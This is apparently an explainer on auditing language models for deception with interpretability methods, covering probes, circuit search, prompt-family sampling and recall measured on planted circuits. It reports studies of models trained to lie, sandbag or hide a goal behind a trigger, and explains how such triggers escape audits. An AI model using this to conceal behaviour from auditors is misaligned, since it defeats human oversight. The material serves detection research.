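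Training probes on more kinds of deception helps. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of prompts. It tested them on seven of Cooney and colleagues' trained models and one of its own, using only the clearer lies and honest denials. The AUC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, but 0.63 for the one that underperformed on mathematics. On separate tests with AI agents, the probes kept improving as the training set grew. Each smaller training set drew equally from all 28 families, so this improvement reflects more examples per family, and an auditor can't use it to estimate what a 29th family would add.

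### Shared heads and shared directions

A probe can fail to transfer even if the model uses the same components. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that many of the heads involved when a model agrees with a user's false claim (sycophancy) are also involved when it agrees with an opinion. But the heads' outputs in the two cases pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe for one direction would miss the other.

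Pandey also compared sycophancy with instructed lying in seven models, ranking heads by how much their output differed between the two conditions of each task. In Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 heads for instructed lying were also in the top 15 for sycophancy. The shared fraction ranged from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B. Chance would give an overlap of about one head. An auditor who searched only with sycophancy prompts would have missed a quarter to three quarters of the top heads for instructed lying, depending on the model. The full rankings agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.93, so some of the missed heads probably ranked just below the cut-off.

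The best evidence that components carry over comes from *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), which placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception: a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. No prompt told the models to deceive. The researchers looked for the sentence in the model's reasoning after which a deceptive outcome became much more likely. They then replaced the values of attention heads with those from an honest continuation of the same text and measured how far the probability of the deceptive sentence fell.

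They selected the heads using the card game alone, and the lists contained 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads. Patching these heads lowered the probability by 46% to 75% on new card games and by 31% to 77% in the other four situations. Patching random sets of heads typically lowered it by less than 15%. Heads found with one kind of prompt can therefore matter for quite different kinds. But the researchers stopped adding heads once patching halved the probability in the card game, so the lists were not meant to be complete. The models may also use heads in the other situations that they don't use in the card game, and none of the five situations involves sandbagging.

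Results for SAE features are less encouraging, though preliminary. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying about their role helped them win. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during the lies, and adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the lying. Such labels describe the text on which a feature is active, so some of these features may respond to stories about deceit rather than to the model's own lies.

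### Circuits for single prompts

The components a model uses can vary between prompts, even within one narrow task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this variation for six tasks in five models, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They then built a consensus circuit from the components that appear in at least a share P of those circuits, and measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit it covers.

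With the threshold P at 50%, the consensus covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. Coverage fell at stricter thresholds. It averaged 38.5% for heads and MLP blocks when a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit, and it was already close to zero for neurons at a threshold of 85%. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

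The neuron result may exaggerate the variation. The models have roughly 230,000 to 350,000 neurons, so the top 10% for one prompt includes at least 23,000, and many of those probably have tiny effects whose ranking is mostly noise. Ablating the few neurons that did recur usually did far more damage than ablating random ones. Even so, a consensus list is a poor choice for an auditor who wants to know what could produce a behavior, because a neuron that drives deception on 5% of prompts fails a 50% threshold, however strong its effect on those prompts.

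### One mechanism or several

If different prompts give different circuits, the model may be using several mechanisms, or the search may be returning different parts of one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* presents evidence for several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task that asks which object is in which box, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mix of the two datasets scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as good as or better than each task's own circuit. These scores alone would not reveal that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

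The same can happen within a task. The researchers varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The one-way transfers are ambiguous because one variant's mechanism may include the other's.

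*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the second reading. The researchers had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of words, and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, and those for common and rare words looked different. But connections found only for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one range also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search itself. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

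These findings are compatible, because swapping common words for rare ones doesn't change the task's structure, while moving from the first object to the eighth may require different computation. Deceiving by instruction and feigning inability differ from each other more than the tasks in either of those pairs do, so an auditor should expect some new components but shouldn't assume that each one belongs to a new mechanism. One check is to ablate each new component on the earlier prompts too. If the effect there is large enough, the choice of prompts doesn't explain why the earlier search missed the component.

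### Prompt families as sampling units

An auditor can measure how much the choice of prompts matters by treating each family of prompts as one unit of sampling effort. A family is a distinct way of eliciting the behavior, such as instructing the model to lie or rewarding it for hiding a defect. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the families before searching, with several hundred prompts in each.
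2. Search each family separately, using the same method, threshold and type of ablation. The method must stay fixed because changing it can alter the list more than changing the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits of heads and MLP blocks from two attribution methods for one task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.
3. Confirm each find on new prompts from the same family.
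4. Record which families revealed each component, and plot the running total against the number of families.
5. Hold out each family in turn, and calculate what share of its components the other families had already revealed.

In the following invented example, an auditor searches for deception features in a fixed dictionary, adding 100 prompts at a time.

| Prompts added | New components | Running total |
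|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying, first 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Instructed lying, second 100 | 4 | 19 |
| Instructed lying, third 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Instructed lying, fourth 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Concealment, first 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Concealment, second 100 | 2 | 32 |
| Concealment, third 100 | 0 | 32 |
| Sandbagging, first 100 | 5 | 37 |
| Sandbagging, second 100 | 1 | 38 |
| Sandbagging, third 100 | 0 | 38 |

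The auditor finds 20 components using 400 prompts about instructed lying, only 53% of those it eventually finds, even though the curve of components found is flat by then and the search looks saturated. The first 100 prompts about concealment add 10 more components, and the curve then flattens again until the auditor tries prompts about sandbagging.

The order of the families affects the shape of the curve, so the auditor should average over all possible orders. If F is the number of families and fᵢ is the number that revealed component i, the chance that m randomly chosen families all miss the component is

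C(F − fᵢ, m) / C(F, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Subtracting the sum of these chances from the total gives the average curve. To calculate it here, the auditor needs to know which families revealed each component.

| Revealed by | Components |
|---|---|
| Instructed lying only | 7 |
| Concealment only | 9 |
| Sandbagging only | 6 |
| Instructed lying and concealment | 7 |
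| Instructed lying and sandbagging | 2 |
| Concealment and sandbagging | 3 |
| All three | 4 |

The average total is 19.3 components with one family, 30.7 with two and 38 with three. The third family adds 7.3 on average, so the curve is still rising steeply. The last increase always equals the number of components found in exactly one family divided by the number of families, here 22/3, because each of those components is new at that step only when its own family comes last.

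Holding out whole families also suggests that the search has missed components. Concealment and sandbagging prompts together reveal 13 of the 20 components behind instructed lying (65%). The same test reveals 14 of 23 components for concealment (61%) and 9 of 15 for sandbagging (60%). If the auditor instead held out the last 100 prompts about instructed lying, the other 300 would reveal all 20 components, a misleading score of 100%. Chao's bound, with families in place of runs, suggests at least 13 more components, but three families are too few for a reliable estimate.

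Merrill and Srivastava used a similar design to predict when a model's reasoning would turn toward deception. They trained predictors on four of their five situations and tested them on the fifth. Predictors based on wording performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.54, while those that combined attention patterns with activations scored 0.68 to 0.76.

The result also depends on how different the families are. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 named types of deception, and the probes' scores fell into only four groups. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave especially similar scores. An auditor who used those six types as families might see the curve flatten because they had run nearly the same test six times. Grouping similar families before plotting the curve reduces this problem.

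### Triggers nobody tried

Holding out prompt families tests how well the auditor's prompts cover one another, but it doesn't test coverage of kinds of prompts the auditor never thought of. Suppose a model deceives only when the prompt contains a particular code word of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, and the components that respond to the code word may be inactive for all the others. If so, and the auditor never tries the code word, the accumulation curve will look the same whether or not those components exist.

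Testing random prompts from the model's actual use can reveal components whose triggers are common in practice. If an auditor tests 3,000 such prompts and none depends on an unlisted component, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of prompts in actual use do. But a code word might appear once in a billion prompts, or only after someone decides to use it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model whose behavior depended on what the system prompt said about the user. If the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about renting computer chips toward a fictional company and denied having this goal. If the user was on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, their probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free users, although the weights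 were the same. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in the free-tier setting, in which case the probe had no lie to detect.

Including an example of the hidden behavior in the prompt may partly remedy this. For the model that underperformed on mathematics, the probe's AUC on the model's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 with such an example. But an auditor can use this approach only after seeing the model show the behavior.

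## Checking the estimate on models whose mechanism is known

An auditor can't check these estimates on the model under audit, because nobody has a full list of its components. But researchers can build models around a mechanism they designed, and an auditor who runs the same search on such a model can count exactly what the search misses. The auditor can use the result to correct the count for the real model, or to check whether an estimator gives the right total.

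### Seeded faults and the recall correction

The idea comes from software testing, where engineers call it fault seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. Someone plants known faults in a program, and testers look for as many faults as they can without knowing which were planted. If they find 60% of the planted faults, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones.

Suppose an auditor plants 20 components in a model and the search recovers 12 of them, a recall of 60%. If the search also finds 45 real components, then

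real total = 45 × 20 / 12 = 75

and about 30 are missing. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, with the planted components in the role of the marked fish.

Twenty components give only a rough measure of recall. The exact 95% binomial interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 36% to 81%, so the total could be from 56 to 125. Chance also affects the 45, which widens the range a little. If the search recovered 120 out of 200, the interval for recall would be 53% to 67% and the total would lie between 67 and 85. If it recovered all 20 out of 20, recall could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, so up to seven real components could still be missing.

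If five of the 45 real finds fail confirmation, the estimated total falls from 75 to 67.

Planting more components narrows the interval, but it doesn't correct the error that arises if planted components are easier to find than real ones. If the search finds 60% of the planted components but only 40% of the real ones, the true total is about 112, and the error can't be detected from the counts.

### What is known about each test model

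Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and so knows the network's complete mechanism. But the network differs greatly from a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that its features never share dimensions, whereas features in trained models often seem to.

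InterpBench is their attempt at something more realistic. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to copy the mechanism of a reference model. For 85 of them the reference is a Tracr model, and for the other it is a simplified IOI circuit. In a typical case, the researchers assign each component of the reference to a head or MLP block in the new network. Training then penalizes three kinds of error:

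1. A wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. A mismatch after a swap inside the circuit. A swap is activation patching, applied here to both networks, which should then give the same output.
3. A change in the output after a swap outside the circuit.

Without the third penalty, components outside the circuit influenced the output. For the 16 models in the main tests, training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation input.

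For these models, researchers know which heads and MLP blocks determine the output when values from one input replace those from another input of the same task. They know less about constant contributions, which the training allows components outside the circuit to make. When Gupta and colleagues set components' outputs to zero (zero ablation), some components outside the circuit affected the model's output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

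The size of a known circuit also depends on which connections are counted. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* warns that copying only the connections listed in InterpBench can omit contributions from the circuit's components. The researchers therefore kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which gave between 72 and 587 connections in each of the ten models.

*MIB* consists mainly of tasks for four pretrained models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so the benchmark scores searches on them by faithfulness. The only model in the benchmark with a known circuit is one that its developers trained, using InterpBench's method, to implement a specific IOI circuit.

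Developers know even less about models that they have fine-tuned to hide something, such as Cooney and colleagues' 13 versions of Qwen. They know which behavior they trained in, and often what triggers it, but not which components produce it. An auditor can therefore use these models to test whether a search finds anything at all, or to measure how much of the behavior remains after ablating the components it found, but not to calculate recall. Restricting fine-tuning to a few chosen layers would help only partly, because the new behavior may also rely on components that existed before.

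### Recall on InterpBench

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three searches on the 16 main InterpBench models. EAP is attribution patching applied to connections. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two activations instead of using one point. CircuitLasso, the paper's own method, fits a sparse linear regression that predicts the activations of later components from those of earlier ones, without using ablation or the model's gradients.

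| Method | Connections missed per model | False connections per model | Missed connections as a share of all errors | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% | 30% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% | 40% |

For all three methods, most errors were missed connections. EAP missed 70% of the circuit, EAP-IG 51% and CircuitLasso 60%. Missed connections make up a larger share of CircuitLasso's errors than of EAP's, even though CircuitLasso misses fewer, because it adds few false ones. The share of a method's errors that are missed connections should therefore not be confused with the share of the circuit it missed.

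With an average recall of 49%, 45 real finds would give an estimated total of about 92. But EAP-IG's recall varied greatly from model to model. Two of the circuits had eight connections each, and EAP-IG found 75% of the connections in one and 25% in the other. Those rates would give totals of 60 and 180. In another model, none of the three methods found any of the three true connections. The earlier binomial interval doesn't account for this variation, because it treats every planted component as a separate test. An auditor should treat each planted circuit as one test, much as Theodoro widened the interval to account for differences between agent sessions.

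An auditor can't detect such omissions from a circuit's behavior. In the ten InterpBench models that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examined, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as known circuits of the same size. To measure recall, an auditor therefore has to compare the parts listed in the recovered circuit with those in the known one.

Many studies report ROC-AUC instead of recall. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network on known circuits and used it to score the connections in 16 models it had not seen. The median ROC-AUC was 0.946, and another method they adapted reached 0.950. Recall can still be low when ROC-AUC is this high. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections and ten belong to the circuit. With a ROC-AUC of 0.95, a true connection has on average about 50 false ones ranked above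 it, so the top ten could omit most of the circuit. To correct a count, an auditor needs the recall at the threshold the real search used.

### Agreement with the published IOI circuit

Researchers often treat the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small as a known answer. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each of six methods with 15 heads from that circuit. They also measured how much of the behavior each method's circuit recovered when they patched everything outside it.

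| Method | Published heads recovered | Behavior recovered under patching |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 67% | 100% |
| EAP | 60% | 100% |
| EAP-IG | 60% | 100% |
| IBCircuit | 33% | 49% |
| ACDC | 13% | 21% |
| CD-T | 0% | 89% |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a different path between the two activations. All three EAP methods reproduced the behavior perfectly, but each left at least a third of the published heads out of its top 15. The patching scores come from circuits with more than 15 components, so those circuits may have included some of the missing heads at lower ranks.

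CD-T, which traces contributions forward through the network, recovered 89% of the behavior but none of the published heads. Of the 15 components it selected, 12 were MLP blocks, which are not on the published list. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those the model performs nearly as well without. Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to converting its list of connections into a fixed number of components. But ACDC was among the best methods when Gupta and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, so a recall figure applies to a particular way of running a search, not to the method in general.

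These percentages also don't measure recall in the sense fault seeding requires, because people found the IOI circuit by searching, and it failed the strictest completeness test in the original study. A method that recovers 60% of the circuit agrees with 60% of what that earlier search found, and some of the other components the method finds may be real ones that the search missed.

### Testing an estimator

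An auditor can also use known circuits to test whether an estimate of the total is reliable. The auditor runs two or more searches on each circuit, estimates the total with a 95% interval without using the known answer, and checks whether the interval contains the true number. If the method works, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true number.

For example, suppose a planted circuit has 40 components. One search finds 24 of them, another finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 24 × 20 / 15 = 32, give or take 5. The searches have already found 29 different components, so the interval starts at 29 instead of 27 and ends at 37. It doesn't contain 40, so the auditor records a failure.

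The same test measures how dependent the two searches are, which an auditor can't work out from their lists on an ordinary model. If the searches were independent, both would miss 9 × 5 / 15 = 3 components. They both missed 11, so the odds ratio is 11/3, or about 3.7. In the earlier refusal example, an odds ratio of 3.7 would raise the estimated number of missed components from 2.5 to about 9. Repeating the test on many planted circuits would give the range of odds ratios that Sun and colleagues' method needs, which the auditor would otherwise have to guess.

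A useful test needs many circuits. An interval that contains the true value only 80% of the time still has a 14% chance of containing it in at least 15 of 16 models, which would look like success. With all 86 InterpBench models, the chance of containing it in at least 90% of them would be roughly 1%.

The circuits also have to be large enough. Nine of the 16 that Yin and colleagues used have only two listed connections, and EAP-IG found exactly one in each. Suppose a second search also finds one. If it is the same connection, the estimated total is one, and if it is the other, the estimate is infinite. Chapman's correction changes these estimates to one and three. None of them equals the true total of two, so circuits this small can't show whether the estimator would work on larger ones.

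No published study appears to have tested an estimator of this kind on circuits. The InterpBench studies score the searches but don't estimate a total from them. Theodoro's study of agents' logs is a good template for such a test.

### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

A recall figure from planted circuits will mislead an auditor if learned mechanisms are harder to find, and there are several reasons to expect they are. InterpBench models are very small, and each performs a single task, whereas a language model's components serve many tasks at once. Researchers also keep only the mechanisms they manage to plant. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 new cases to InterpBench, only 8 passed their check.

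Another difference is that training penalizes any backup that the reference model lacks. After a swap inside the circuit, the new network must give the same output as the reference model, and a backup that restored the original answer would break that match. A search could therefore have perfect recall on InterpBench and still miss every dormant backup in a language model.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* provides indirect evidence that planted circuits are easier. When replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness was higher for the worse of two automatically found circuits in 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench models, compared with 18.0% in pretrained models. The two groups differ in their tasks and in the circuits compared, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

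Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that InterpBench is at least more realistic than Tracr. They ran ACDC on Tracr-compiled, InterpBench and ordinarily trained models for 11 tasks, then ablated everything ACDC had rejected. The InterpBench models' accuracy tracked the ordinary models' accuracy more closely than the compiled models' did. Circuits also seemed harder to find in the InterpBench models than in the compiled ones. But these tests used small models, so they don't show how InterpBench or compiled models compare with a large language model.

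They also argue that a search which fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on the most capable ones. If so, an auditor could treat recall on InterpBench as an upper limit. But planted circuits can be harder for some methods to find. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right answer. This may have handicapped EAP, which relies on gradients, for a reason that does not apply to ordinary models.

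In *MIB*, patching each connection individually gave the best faithfulness result for IOI in GPT-2 small. On the model with a known IOI circuit, however, the same method had the lowest ROC-AUC of any tested, at 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores. The researchers suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method. The two results also use different measures, but they show that a method's rank on a planted circuit may not carry over to a natural one.

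An auditor can reduce the problem by planting components of varying difficulty, including weak ones and ones that are rarely active, and calculating recall separately for each kind. The auditor should also be able to plant backups by writing them into the reference program that the new network learns to copy. Suppose the 12 planted components recovered in the first example were 9 of 10 strong ones and 3 of 10 weak ones, and the 45 real finds are 30 strong and 15 weak. The estimated total is then 30/0.9 + 15/0.3, or about 83 instead of 75. Weak components account for 50 of these, but that estimate is very uncertain because the 95% interval for 3 out of 10 runs from 7% to 65%. There could be as few as 23 weak components or more than 200.
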